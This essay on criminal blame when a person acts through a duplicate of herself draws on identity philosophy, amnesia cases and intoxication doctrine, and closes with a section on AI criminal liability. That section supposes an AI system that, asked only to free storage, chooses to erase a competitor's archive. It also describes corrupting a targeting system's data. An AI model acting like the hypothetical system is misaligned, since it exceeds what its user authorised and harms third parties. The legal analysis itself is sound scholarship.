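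Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how much people blame someone for what their duplicate did. Psychologists have studied whether people regard duplicates as the same person. Earlier studies found that people can think of one person as several individuals at once, but in De Freitas and Rips's *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, most participants did not do this when they had any reason to favour one candidate over another. De Freitas and Rips asked about identity, though, and someone could think that Ada and her copy are different people and still hold Ada fully responsible for sending it.

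The existing experiments suggest two opposite predictions. If people are lenient because a second party is there to take the blame, they should be less lenient towards Ada when the second party looks like Ada herself. If a longer chain of events is enough to make them lenient, they should be as lenient when she acts through her copy as when she acts through a stranger. An experiment could test this by telling one group that Ada erased the archive herself, another that she tricked a stranger into erasing it, and a third that she tricked her copy into erasing it.

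## Is a copy another person, and does that change who is to blame?

Before anyone can say whether Ada's copy makes her less to blame, they have to decide whether her story involves one person or two. The law faces the same choice, because several of the rules on innocent agency speak of acting through "another person". In version 1, where Ada tells the copy that the archive is obsolete, a short argument suggests that the choice makes no difference:

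1. The copy is either the same person as Ada or a different person.
2. If the copy is the same person as Ada, then Ada erased the archive herself.
3. If the copy is a different person, then Ada erased the archive through an innocent agent.
4. Someone who destroys an archive through an innocent agent is as responsible as someone who destroys it personally.
5. So Ada is fully responsible for the erasure, whoever the copy is.

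We can call this the dilemma argument. It is attractive because a court could convict Ada without settling what makes someone the same person, which philosophers have disputed since the seventeenth century. The fourth premise comes from the poisoning cases. It holds for crimes defined by their results, but not for every wrong, since Ada may escape blame for a museum visit that only her copy made. The second and third premises both depend on assumptions about identity, even though they look obvious.

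### What happens to a person who divides

In the dilemma argument, "the same person" means numerically the same person. Two new copies of a novel are exactly alike, but they are two books, so philosophers would call them qualitatively but not numerically identical.

The best-known account of personal identity derives from John Locke, who tied being the same person to memory and to being accountable for what one has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) gives the modern version, in which a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are uniquely psychologically continuous. Psychological continuity means that overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits connect the two.

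The word "uniquely" is there because of a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit used in 1984. In it, either half of a man's brain could carry on his whole mental life equally well. A surgeon transplants one half into each of his two brothers, whose own brains have failed, and both patients wake up remembering the man's life. They can't both be him, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people. There is also no reason to pick one over the other. That leaves the possibility that he is neither. This is the no-branching condition, under which a person who divides does not continue as either successor.

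If Ada is a program, and a computer starts two processes from the same saved state, her case is just like the surgeon's. The case seems different if she has a human body, and a machine scans it and builds a second one across town, because only the woman who steps out of the scanner has Ada's original body. Theories that identify a person with a living body imply that this woman is Ada and the other is somebody new. But if personal identity is purely psychological, there is no obvious reason why having the original body should make one of them Ada rather than the other.

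David Lewis avoided the problem by holding that there were two people even before the division. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares them to two roads that share a stretch before separating. *Survival and Identity*, an explanation of the theory, describes how Lewis can still say there seemed to be only one. Two people are "identical at a time" if they share everything at that time, so someone who counts this way finds one person before the division and two afterwards.

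Critics object that Lewis's view counts too many people, a problem that *Lewis and multiple occupancy* (1999), a set of course notes, calls "overpopulation". The number of people at a given time also depends on what happens later. If Ada decides against being copied, there was only ever one of her, but if she goes ahead, two people have been living her life since childhood, and both were defendants when a court fined her for speeding ten years ago.

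In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker compares people to texts. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, those are twenty tokens of one type. *Hamlet* is also a type, and it would survive the loss of Shakespeare's manuscript as long as one faithful copy remained. Walker applies the same distinction to a person and their duplicates. They are different tokens, so in one sense only one of them can be the original. But they are all tokens of one type, and in that sense there can be many of the same person.

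Parfit accepted that the man in the surgeon's case is neither patient, but denied that this was bad for him, because everything he had reason to care about in surviving continues in both patients. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity. One person can have these with two successors at once.

### Before or after the split

What these theories imply for version 1 depends partly on when Ada acts. She may think of the plan and tell the lie once the copy exists, or she may prepare everything before she divides. In the second case, she writes a note saying that the archive is obsolete and arranges for the copy to find it but not remember her writing it. After she divides, the Ada who stays at the desk doesn't have to do anything more.

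| Theory | Ada lies after the split | Ada prepares everything before the split |
|---|---|---|
| A person is a living body | Ada deceived another person | Ada deceived another person |
| No-branching | A new person with Ada's memories deceived another new person | The planner no longer exists, and neither successor is her |
| Lewis's two people | One of the two deceived the other | Both made the plan, and one of them unknowingly carried it out |
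| Walker's types | One person, as two tokens, told the lie and believed it | One person, as two tokens, planned the erasure and unknowingly carried it out |
| Continuity without identity | Whoever told the lie answers for it | Anyone sufficiently continuous with the planner may answer for it |

If the lie comes after the split, no-branching makes it little harder to blame the woman at the desk. On that view she is not the Ada who existed yesterday, but she told the lie herself, knowing what it would do. She meets every condition for acting through an innocent agent, so she could be charged as a new person.

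Lewis's theory gives the same result for a lie told after the split, but if Ada wrote the note before dividing, it has the awkward consequence that the copy is one of the two people who wrote it. On this theory, both successors answer for their shared past because each is connected to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that it isn't clear why this connection doesn't also make each answer for what the other does later. Theodore Sider, who defends a theory of this kind, insists that it doesn't, but according to the encyclopedia he doesn't say why.

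The encyclopedia also describes Marya Schechtman's view, on which there may be no general answer about who the copy is. She ties our identity to the way human beings live and treat one another. If someone divided once, she thinks, each successor would be a person like us, but neither would be the original, because spouses, employers and banks would have to treat them so differently. If people divided all the time, they would live a different form of life, and the conditions for being the same human being would not apply to them. If Ada belonged to such a society, its courts would have to work out their own rules.

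### One person who knows and does not know

Suppose that the copy really is Ada. By the second premise, she then erased the archive herself, as if she had pressed the key. But the knowledge and the act were separate, as they were with the court order about the museum. One person performed the act and had the guilty mind, but no single stream of thought contained both.

Pooling everything the person knows in any of her streams would be the simplest way to join them, but it would convict people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose one Ada opens a message saying that the rival still uses the archive. At the same moment another Ada, who has had no contact with her, erases it during a routine clean-up they both agreed on last month. Nobody lied to anyone, and neither had the chance to put the two facts together. Yet under the pooling rule, one person deliberately erased the archive knowing that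 the rival still used it.

A fairer rule would count one stream's knowledge toward blame for another stream's act only if the first stream used that knowledge to bring about the act. Under this rule, the knowledge of the Ada who lied would count, but that of the Ada who happened to read a message would not. But this is nearly the rule the law uses for innocent agents.

For an ordinary result crime, a court could also avoid joining the streams by treating the lie as Ada's criminal act and the loss of the archive as its result. The Ada who told the lie intended that result when she told it, so act and fault coincide in one stream. The joining rule matters more for a conduct crime such as burglary, where the copy enters the building and the Ada at the desk knows why that is forbidden.

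Calling the copy "Ada" doesn't make the case simpler, because the court still has to trace the erasure back to the lie. Statutes that require "another person" would also fit the case badly, although the American federal rule could apply to a person who causes her own act elsewhere.

The same-person view also implies that if Ada is guilty, so is the copy, even though it believed what it was told and had no reason to doubt it. If the copy is another person, it is innocent. The dilemma argument doesn't settle whether the copy is guilty, because its conclusion concerns only the original.

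### A planner who no longer exists

The third premise faces a problem when Ada prepares everything before the split. On the no-branching theory, the planner no longer exists when the copy finds the note. The copy erased the archive in good faith. The woman at the desk remembers writing the note, but on this theory she can truthfully say that she didn't exist when it was written. The dilemma argument is right that the planner was responsible, but the planner can't be convicted because she no longer exists.

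The woman at the desk could have warned the copy. In *Miller*, the squatter was guilty because he let a fire burn after he had started it. She would answer that she started nothing, and people usually have no legal duty to prevent harm that someone else has set in motion.

The same manoeuvre would work for crimes committed without a go-between. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical man who robs a bank and then divides. Both successors remember the robbery, still feel the thrill of the getaway and intend to enjoy the money. If people can be responsible only for what they themselves did, and neither successor is the robber, then neither is responsible for the robbery, and anyone with a copying machine could escape blame for any crime in the same way.

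A defender of no-branching could reply that the robber has not escaped punishment, because dividing ended his existence, and few punishments are worse. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) rejects this reply. Suppose a man who is about to divide could take a pill that would destroy one half of his brain as soon as the two halves separated. Only one successor would be left, so on the no-branching theory the pill would save the man's life. Yet Pummer thinks the man would have no self-interested reason to take it, since dividing would leave him no worse off. If dividing is as good as ordinary survival for the person who does it, it can't count as a punishment.

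Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, uses this kind of case to argue that there are good moral reasons to reject any account of personal identity with a no-branching condition, especially for criminal punishment. He also rejects Lewis's view that such cases involve two people, and proposes an account based on types and tokens instead.

His earlier paper uses a similar argument against the view that a person is a body. McCoy and Hatfield have invented a replicating machine and want to kill each other. McCoy thinks a person survives wherever his psychology does, while Hatfield thinks a person dies with his body. If the law adopts Hatfield's view, McCoy can kill him and then step into the machine. The law must treat this as a murder followed by a suicide, and the man who steps out as a new person with no criminal record. McCoy expects to be that man and go unpunished,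 so the law would not deter him. If the law adopts McCoy's view, neither man can use the machine to escape punishment. Walker proposes that when the metaphysical arguments are evenly balanced, such practical effects may decide which view the law should adopt.

A reader who discussed the paper online reversed the example. Suppose Hatfield hates McCoy so much that he is willing to have his own memory and personality transformed after the murder. If the law identifies people by their psychology, the peaceful man who wakes up in Hatfield's body is not the murderer. If Hatfield believes that people are their bodies, he will think he has survived and escaped punishment. The objection shows that a psychological rule also has a loophole. The bodily rule still has its own, which suggests that responsibility shouldn't depend entirely on either.

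Walker's own theory also has difficulty with version 1. If guilt belongs to the type, and all its tokens share it, then the deceived copy is as guilty as Ada, and so is a backup of her that spent the whole day switched off. Walker could avoid this by holding each token responsible only for what it did, or for what the token it came from did before the copying. But then guilt depends on the tokens' history, and it no longer matters that they belong to one type. It is also hard to say when a copy stops being a token of the original's type. Ada's copy lacks some of her knowledge from the start, and the two will grow less alike over time.

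Two later papers criticise the theory more generally. Nekhaev's *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (2023) objects to treating people as types, because types are abstract entities. Mertsalov's *In defence of the standard psychological theory* (2023) argues that the type view is untenable and that the ordinary psychological theory can already deal with responsibility in cases of branching.

### Responsibility without identity

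The bank robber goes free only if two claims are both true: that dividing ends a person's existence, and that only the person who did a wrong can be responsible for it. Walker rejects the first. David Shoemaker accepts the first but rejects the second in his 2012 article *Responsibility without Identity*.

The second claim sounds like common sense, and the obvious counterexamples don't refute it. Parents sometimes answer for what their children do, and accomplices for what robbers do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the parent is really responsible for bad parenting and the accomplice for helping. Capps thinks the law should treat helpers in roughly this way. But neither of a bank robber's two successors helped with the robbery or failed to prevent it, so if they are guilty, they are guilty of the robbery itself.

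Pummer argues for holding them guilty. He imagines a man who commits a murder and a week later has an accident that separates the halves of his brain. If only the left half survives, in a new body, everyone who believes in deserved punishment should agree that the survivor deserves it, because he is the murderer. If the right half also survives, in another body a hundred miles away, the first survivor still has the same brain half, memories and character as in the first case. It would be very strange if he no longer deserved punishment because the other half had survived too.

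Pummer calls each survivor a "continuer" of the murderer, meaning someone who would have been the murderer if the other survivor hadn't existed. When a continuer asks how he can deserve punishment for what someone else did, Pummer answers, "because you are this person's continuer". In Pummer's view, only a "technicality involving the logic of identity" keeps the continuer from being the murderer.

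Pummer acknowledges that the argument has a limit, since someone who is certain that desert requires identity could treat these cases as a reason to give up the idea of desert. Parfit similarly thought one could defensibly claim that, without some deep further fact of identity, nobody deserves punishment for anything, though he thought one could defensibly deny it too. Even if that claim were true, it wouldn't give Ada any special advantage, because wrongdoers who had never been copied wouldn't deserve punishment either.

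Someone who bases responsibility on continuity still has to say what kind of continuity it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Johann, who behaves immorally and then changes into Sebastian, a man with an entirely different psychology. If a tumour causes the change slowly enough, an unbroken chain of small psychological steps connects the two, yet it seems wrong to blame Sebastian for what Johann did. In the opposite case, an injury breaks most of the chain but leaves the trait that led to the wrong, and the person may still seem blameworthy. The encyclopedia therefore suggests looking for an account of what makes an action someone's own. Whether it is might depend more on the person's central traits and values than on continuity.

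A copy shows why such an account has to include history as well. Ada's copy shares her values and her grudge. If resemblance were enough to make an action one's own, a lie that Ada told after the split would also be the copy's, even though the copy was its victim. Pummer's notion of a continuer avoids this. Each survivor of the accident is a continuer of the man who divided, but neither is a continuer of the other. Responsibility can pass from him to each of them, but not from one survivor to the other.

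Pummer applies this to a case that resembles Ada's. A man who is about to divide intends one successor to rob a bank and the other to write a cheque to a malaria charity, and each does his part. Pummer thinks that the donor may deserve punishment because he is a continuer of somebody who formed a bad intention, but that what he deserves doesn't depend on whether the other successor commits the robbery. At most, the robbery is evidence of what the man intended.

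If this applied to version 1, the woman at the desk would be responsible for wanting the archive destroyed but not for its destruction. But the two cases differ in what the active successor knows. Pummer's robber knows that he is robbing a bank and could change his mind, so on Kadish's account the robbery is his own choice. Ada's copy makes no informed choice. The note works like a time bomb, and a bomber who dies before the explosion has still killed the people in the building. Ada had done everything needed to destroy the archive before she divided, so her continuer inherits responsibility for doing that, not just for wanting the archive destroyed.

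Nekhaev also wants to hold the original guilty without treating the copy as the same person, but bases this on agency law, the part of private law that holds one person responsible for what another does on their behalf. This suits a copy that runs errands for its original. A criminal court would need to limit it, though, because private law often makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes even when the employers have done nothing wrong. If Ada is honest and her copy chooses on its own to commit a crime, she shouldn't go to prison for it.

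### How much of the dilemma argument stands

The dilemma argument reaches the right conclusion about version 1, but it depends on the philosophy of identity more than it is meant to. It assumes that Ada still exists after the copying, which is false on the no-branching theory. It also treats the same-person case as simple, direct wrongdoing, although a court would have to connect one stream's knowledge with another stream's act.

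A better argument does not depend on whether the copy is Ada. Somebody who wanted the archive destroyed deceived the copy, and the deception led to the erasure without anyone making a free and informed choice in between. Whoever deceived the copy is responsible for the loss of the archive. So is any later person who carries on the deceiver's life with the same memories, values and aims, whether or not the two are identical. On every theory in the table, the woman at the desk is either the deceiver or such a successor, whether the deception was a note written before the split or a lie told after it.

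The copy's innocence is less certain. If Ada told the lie after the split, the copy is innocent, because it does not continue the life of the person who lied. But if she had already planned it before the split, the copy also continues the planner's life, and it is harder to say whether losing the memory of the plan is enough to make it innocent.

When the copy knows everything, as in version 2, Ada is guilty whether or not the copy is another person, but her legal role still depends on which it is. If the copy is another person, Ada is an accessory to its crime. If the copy is Ada, she is the only offender and so a principal, because there is no one else for her to be an accessory to.

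### If the copy is a thing

The first premise of the dilemma argument leaves out the possibility that the law might treat the copy as Ada's property and not as a person, perhaps because it is software. Ada would then have used a tool, as Peter did with his drone, and would be guilty of destroying the archive herself.

For Ada, this is the worst way to classify a copy that knows what it is doing. In version 2, the copy's willingness would have no legal effect, so she would be the sole perpetrator and no longer an accessory. In version 3, how much the copy suspected would not matter, because a tool cannot be reckless. The copy would escape punishment in every version, but it would also have no rights to protect it from deletion.

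Walker would object to classifying the copy in this way just because it runs on a computer. He says the idea that flesh is morally superior to silicon is like racism. If he is right, the law would wrong the copy, but Ada couldn't use that as a defence. She would be asking the court to recognise her copy as a person so that she could blame it, and in version 1 there is nothing to blame it for.

Classifying the copy as a thing causes a more serious problem if Ada is software too. A court that calls the copy a thing because it is a program would have to call Ada a thing for the same reason. It could then convict neither of them and would have to look for a human who set Ada to work, or who should have stopped her.

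## Is a copy innocent if it once held the plan and no longer remembers it?

Suppose the law treats Ada's copy as a person. If Ada made the copy before she thought of destroying the archive, and then lied to the copy, this early copy is as innocent as a nurse deceived into giving poison. But Ada might instead spend an afternoon working out the plan, and that evening make a trimmed copy, which lacks her memories of the afternoon.

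Both copies believe the archive is obsolete when they erase it, but the trimmed copy comes from a mind that had already decided to commit the crime.

### Does forgetting end responsibility?

Locke would probably acquit the trimmed copy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held people accountable only for actions to which their present consciousness extends, which readers usually take to mean actions they remember. He saw no difference between being punished for any other action and being created miserable. The trimmed copy would experience punishment in much this way, because it would not remember what it was being punished for.

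But on this view, a murderer could clear himself by taking a pill to forget the murder. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century critic of Locke, argued that people can remember only their own experiences, so an experience must be theirs before they can remember it. Memory can show someone what they did, but it doesn't make them the one who did it. If so, removing the copy's memory hides the planning from the copy without changing whose planning it was. This doesn't prove the planning was the copy's. Butler thought a person stays the same because the same substance persists, and a copy may not share the original's substance.

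Thomas Reid, another critic, imagined an old general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general has forgotten this. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Later philosophers repaired the test by accepting chains of overlapping memories, so that the officer's memory connects the general to the boy.

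Overlapping memories don't connect the trimmed copy to the planner, because there is no intermediate stage like the officer. The copy would have to remember a time when it still remembered the planning, and Ada removed every such memory. The connection has to come from the other parts of psychological continuity, in which the copy is very close to the planner. It has the grudge she had that afternoon, and has it because she did. Apart from the problems that branching causes, the copy would continue the planner's life according to psychological continuity theories.

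### Amnesia in court

Guenter Podola stood trial in London in 1959 for murdering a police officer. The Press's *Podola Defence Rests Case* (1959) reports his lawyer's claim that Podola had lost his memory of everything up to July 17, the day after his arrest. The prosecution said he was faking and had "the strongest motive in the world" to do so.

*R. v. Podola* (Brown, 1960) reports that the defence argued Podola was unfit for trial and compared his mind to a railway engine that had shed a carriage and kept going. The jury decided that his amnesia was not genuine. Podola was hanged after the Court of Criminal Appeal held that even genuine amnesia would not have prevented the trial, since he could still enter a plea and follow the case.

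In Brown's account, the court's main reason was practical. If amnesia prevented a trial, anyone who had been too drunk to remember a crime could avoid one. Brown objected that people who have lost their memories can follow their own trials only as spectators. For example, a motorist with concussion might not remember that he drove recklessly because a passenger, who ran away after the crash, had threatened him. He would then not know that he had a defence.

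Courts have partly accepted this point. A judgment published by PacLII, a database of Pacific law, quotes a Scottish judge's view that memory loss can add to the doubts a jury must consider. But memory loss is not a defence. A Ghanaian judgment published by SuperLawGH, citing *Podola*, held this of hysterical amnesia.

*Podola* concerned fitness for trial, not whether someone with amnesia deserves punishment. Still, there would be little point in trying such people if forgetting a crime cancelled their guilt.

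The timing also differs, because Podola claimed to have lost his memory after the shooting, whereas the trimmed copy lost its memory before it erased anything. The comparison therefore suggests the copy may have to answer for the planning, but it doesn't settle whether the copy is guilty of the erasure. Brown's worry applies strongly to the trimmed copy, because it can't say how far the planner had gone before the split, or whether she had second thoughts. The Ada at the desk can answer both questions, but she may prefer to share the blame with the copy.

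### A man who forgets his nights

Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, offers a better argument for the copy. He adapts James Thurber's story about Walter Mitty, a suburban daydreamer. In Sider's version, Mitty daydreams about being a caped vigilante, and every night he gets out of bed and fights crime. Nighttime Mitty remembers his days and his earlier nights, but Daytime Mitty remembers nothing of the nights and doesn't know they happen.

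Sider concludes that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty. Nighttime Mitty can therefore properly regret what he did during the day. Daytime Mitty wants nothing more than to be a vigilante, so the night's adventures would be good news for him if he were going to be the vigilante. Sider thinks they would not be good news, because if Daytime Mitty found out, he would think of the vigilante as a lucky man who was living Mitty's dream in Mitty's body.

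Sider explains this by saying that different relations connect us to our past and our future. Memory gives a later self a reason to identify with an earlier one, while anticipation and intention give an earlier self a reason to identify with a later one. Normally all these relations hold, but in Mitty's case only the connection to the past does.

The case of the trimmed copy is nearly the reverse. The planner can anticipate the copy's morning and intends what the copy will do, but the copy can't remember the planner's afternoon. Someone who followed Sider might conclude that the planner will be the copy, but that the copy was not the planner. This would be a good defence for the copy, since we blame people for what they did in the past.

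But Sider limits one-way identity to extreme cases. Mitty forgets every night, and his nights form a separate part of his life. Sider doesn't extend the idea to an ordinary drunk who can't remember the previous evening. The trimmed copy has lost one afternoon from a life it otherwise remembers, so it is more like the drunk than Mitty. Sider also says that even in ordinary lives, our connections to our past and future may differ in strength, and he leaves open how responsible we are for what our past selves did. The missing memory might therefore reduce the copy's responsibility without removing it.

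The trimmed copy's grudge doesn't count against it. The early copy has the same grudge and would have agreed to the plan just as readily, and being likely to agree to a crime is not a crime. If the trimmed copy is guiltier than the early copy, the reason must be something the planner did.

### Drinking in order to kill

The legal doctrine of *actio libera in causa* (an action free in its cause) covers cases in which a person freely does something that leaves them unable to act freely, and then does what would normally be a crime. It bases liability on the earlier, free act.

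Dimock (2021), in *Actio libera in causa and Intoxication*, describes a woman who is tired of her husband and gets a hypnotist to plant a suggestion that will compel her to poison his dinner a week later. In another of Dimock's examples, a man with epilepsy forgets to take his medication, drives and loses consciousness. The woman set out to cause a death, while the man was at most careless. Dimock thinks we blame such people according to how much they were at fault when they created the condition.

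The leading English authority is the House of Lords' 1961 decision in *Attorney-General for Northern Ireland v Gallagher*. Law Geek Down Under's *50th anniversary of the "Dutch Courage Rule"* (2011) recounts that Gallagher, who had been in and out of a mental hospital, bought a knife and a bottle of whisky during one release, drank most of the whisky at his wife's house and killed her. He later claimed that he had been too drunk to know what he was doing, or that the drink had made him temporarily insane. LawTeacher's *Intoxication Case Summaries* explains that the Lords rejected both defences because he had clearly formed the intention to kill beforehand. Lord Denning described this as drinking for "Dutch courage".

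If Gallagher didn't know what he was doing, this rule combines the intention he formed when sober with the act he committed when drunk. Alldridge objected to adding one person's intention to another person's act in the case of Mrs Richards and the men she hired, but Gallagher's intention and act belonged to the same man. The trimmed copy's case falls between these two, because the intention belonged to someone whose life the copy continues but who also has another successor.

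English law is harsh even on people who get drunk without a plan. Foley (2001), in *Same Problem, Same Solution?*, describes *Majewski*, in which the Lords held that a man could be guilty of assault even though drink and drugs had left him with no intention to attack anyone. They treated getting into that state as reckless, and recklessness was enough for assault. Recklessness would also be enough for destroying the archive. But the Lords justified their decision on the ground that such a man has chosen to become intoxicated, and a copy whose memory someone else removed did not choose to lose it.

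### The offender as his own tool

German lawyers disagree about how to justify *actio libera in causa*. One theory is a version of innocent agency, in which the sober offender uses his later, drunken self as a tool, much as a poisoner uses a nurse. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, or BGH (1996), considered this theory in a case about a Danish van driver who had convictions for drunk driving and no valid licence.

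The man had driven through Germany to the Netherlands and was looking for a hotel. Just after six in the evening he bought alcohol, then drank about five litres of beer and some spirits. He drove back towards Germany and reached the border crossing at Bad Bentheim at about half past nine. Still driving at 70 kilometres an hour or more, he hit and killed two border guards there. The trial court couldn't rule out that he had been too drunk to be responsible. It used *actio libera in causa* to convict him of endangering traffic and driving without a licence, and also convicted him of negligent killing.

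The BGH set aside the convictions for the two driving offences. It held that driving a vehicle is not the same as causing it to move, and that a man who gets drunk is not yet driving, even if he is ready to set off. Calling him his own tool doesn't solve this, because all the sober man did was drink. Moore would presumably disagree, since he describes drunk driving as causing a car to be in motion.

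The court also refused to make an exception to the German code's requirement that offenders be responsible when they commit the act. The code is clear, and the constitution forbids courts to base criminal liability on custom. Swiss legislators had written an exception into their own code. A judgment published by Omnilex describes it as covering people who impair their own consciousness in order to commit a crime while impaired.

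The driver still went to prison. The BGH upheld his conviction for negligent killing and said it needed no special doctrine, because he had caused the deaths by carelessly starting to drink when he should have expected to drive later. The court also convicted him under a separate provision on people who get severely drunk and then commit an unlawful act, but left his four-year sentence unchanged.

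The BGH didn't decide whether *actio libera in causa* applies to other crimes. A Freie Universität Berlin teaching slide, *Anwendungsbereich der actio libera in causa*, lists it as still possible for intentional result crimes but not for conduct crimes. Innocent agency has a similar limit.

### Judging the earlier act by itself

Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, argued that American law treated such cases inconsistently and often irrationally. Some states denied the defence of choosing the lesser evil to anyone who had helped to cause the emergency, even if they were not at fault. In those states, if a faulty exhaust on a man's camper started a forest fire, he could be guilty of arson for burning a firebreak to contain it.

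Robinson proposed judging the two acts separately. A person should normally keep any defence they have for the later act, but a court should also judge what they did to bring about the conditions for that defence, based on their state of mind when they did it. The man with the faulty exhaust would keep his defence, and his earlier conduct would at worst be careless. Someone who started a forest fire to have an excuse for burning a neighbour's barn would keep the defence for burning the barn, but would be guilty of causing its destruction by starting the fire.

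Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks there was never a theoretical problem, because a person can be culpable at one time and blameless later. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, says that most theorists would grant the defence but punish the person for contriving it, while the law usually withholds the defence. He finds the theorists' approach seemingly paradoxical because it treats seeking an excuse as a ground of guilt. But the person is guilty because of the harm they arranged, and the excuse is only part of how they arranged it.

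Robinson denies that someone who creates their own defence in order to commit a crime necessarily has the fault that the crime requires. Dimock objects, asking how anyone could be more at fault than by taking effective steps to make themselves commit it. She seems right in a case as deliberate as Ada's. Her own account is limited to people who lose physical control of what they do, and the trimmed copy doesn't lose it. But Robinson's approach covers any defence, including ignorance.

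His approach also protects someone who forgets for a good reason. Suppose Ada is ashamed of her plan, abandons it and has the memory removed so that it won't tempt her again. A month later, she erases the archive during a routine clean-up without realising that it is her rival's. She once planned to do this, but she didn't have the memory removed in order to carry out the plan, so she has not committed the crime. *Gallagher* doesn't require a different result, because Gallagher still held his intention when he drank.

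Robinson admits that his proposals would complicate statutes and make proof difficult. In a case like this, prosecutors would have to prove why Ada removed the memory, even though she could no longer remember the reason herself.

### What the trimmed copy can answer for

The early copy is the easy case. It is as innocent as the nurse, because *actio libera in causa* and Robinson's proposal both depend on an earlier culpable act, and there is none in its past.

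A case without copying helps in judging the trimmed copy. Ada writes herself a note saying that the archive is obsolete, then takes a drug that removes her memory of the afternoon. The next morning she finds the note and erases the archive. Under *Gallagher*, a court could combine her intention in the afternoon with her act in the morning. On the German theory, she used her ignorant self as a tool to erase the archive. On Robinson's approach, she is blameless in the morning but guilty because of what she did in the afternoon. She is responsible under all three, even though she has forgotten.

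Now suppose that Ada writes the note and then divides, having arranged for one successor to forget the afternoon. The copy that forgets is related to the planner just as the drugged Ada was, except that another successor remembers everything. If Pummer is right that the existence of a second survivor can't remove what the first one deserves, the copy that forgets shares responsibility for setting the trap, although it did nothing wrong in the morning.

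The answer changes if Ada had only formed the plan before dividing, and the Ada at the desk then removed the copy's memory and wrote the note. The copy's past contains only an intention, and the law doesn't punish people for intentions they haven't acted on. Because the lie came after the split, the copy is an innocent agent. One could still think less of it for having wanted to destroy the archive, but it isn't to blame for the loss.

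So a trimmed copy's guilt depends on what its maker did before the split, not on what she was thinking. Even when the copy shares responsibility for the trap, it seems less blameworthy than the Ada at the desk. She knew about the plan all night and could have stopped it with one message, but the copy had no such chance.

Some people would punish the copy anyway, to discourage others from using the same trick. In a 2015 discussion of robot criminals on the blog Conscious Entities, one reader argued that whether to punish a robot's copy should depend on how this would affect the robot's decisions when it plans a crime. If Ada cares about her copy, threatening to punish it might stop her. But threatening her sister or the innocent early copy might stop her too, so deterrence can't show that the trimmed copy deserves punishment.

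The copy can also become guilty through its own conduct. It remembers the morning and the evening but nothing in between, and may wonder what happened. If it also finds a note about its rival's archive and goes ahead without asking anyone, it may be reckless or even wilfully blind.

If the copy suspects nothing, its share in the planner's guilt doesn't reduce the Ada at the desk to an accessory. A common-law court might hesitate to call the copy an innocent agent if it is guilty of the same crime. But the copy's guilt comes only from the trap the planner set, and the Ada at the desk must answer for that trap too.

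## Does criminal law treat an AI as a tool or as a wrongdoer?

If Ada were an AI system, no court today could convict her. Human beings can be prosecuted, and so can companies in many countries, but criminal law treats software as property. A court would look for a person behind Ada, such as the user who instructed her or the company that built her. It would then have to explain how that person had committed a crime that Ada carried out.

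### Hallevy's three models

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, offers three models of liability, one of which, perpetration-via-another, treats the AI as an innocent agent and its programmer or user as the perpetrator. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) compares the AI to a dog whose owner orders it to attack someone. The owner is responsible for the attack because the dog cannot form a guilty mind.

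Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article for Australian barristers, considers this model easy to apply when somebody programmed or used the AI to commit the offence. The model is less suitable when the AI commits an offence because of something it has learned, or when nobody designed its software to commit the offence.

The natural-probable-consequence model covers programmers and users who are closely involved in what the AI does but never meant it to commit an offence. Hallevy borrows the idea from American law on accomplices. If two people plan a burglary and one of them attacks the householder, the other may be liable for the attack as a natural and probable consequence of the burglary. The comparison is loose, because the burglar chose to take part in a crime, while the programmer may have been doing lawful work. Bar News compares the model to criminal negligence instead. For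 example, a programmer who fell far short of reasonable care and created a high risk of death or serious injury could be guilty of manslaughter.

Under the direct liability model, the AI itself is guilty if prosecutors can prove both the conduct and the fault element against it. Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between convicting an AI and convicting a company. The AI and a careless programmer might both be guilty if the AI was not an innocent agent.

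Suppose a man is using Ada, now an AI system, and she erases a competitor's archive. If he told her to erase it and falsely said it was his, he committed the crime through her under the perpetration-via-another model. If he only asked her to free some storage space, and she chose to erase the archive, he may be guilty under the natural-probable-consequence model, provided the erasure was a likely enough result of his request. If Ada knew whose archive it was, the direct liability model could make her guilty too.

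Speeding requires no fault element, which removes one obstacle to convicting an AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, Hallevy's argument implies that a court could hold the program driving a car liable for exceeding the limit. The program would still have to be a defendant that a court can try and punish.

### A machine is not "another person"

The main objection to calling an AI an innocent agent is that the doctrine is unnecessary when the agent is a machine. Peter, who sent a drone to take a wallet, committed theft whether or not the drone counts as an innocent agent.

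Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, objects to applying the Rome Statute's rule on crimes committed "through another person" to autonomous weapons, because a weapon isn't a person. The rule applies whether or not the other person is criminally responsible, but it still requires a person. Coco writes that an AI isn't used like an instrument, since "it *is* an instrument", and would therefore treat the human as having committed the crime directly.

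Gless, Silverman and Weigend likewise conclude that someone who programs a robot to hurt a person has used it as a tool, however intelligent the robot is. Bar News follows them on this point.

Coco adds that the distinction has little practical effect, because the human is a perpetrator either way. This is true of crimes defined by their results, but the distinction could matter for a burglary by robot, where prosecutors would need a way to treat the robot's entry as its owner's.

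The two explanations can also apply to the same attack. In one of Coco's examples, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals for military targets. The enemy's forces use the system without knowing this, and it strikes civilians. Coco compares the specialist to someone pulling a trigger, which describes the specialist's use of the system as a tool. But the specialist has also used the soldiers who launched it, and they are arguably innocent agents, like the police officers whom Bailey sent to Murdock's porch.

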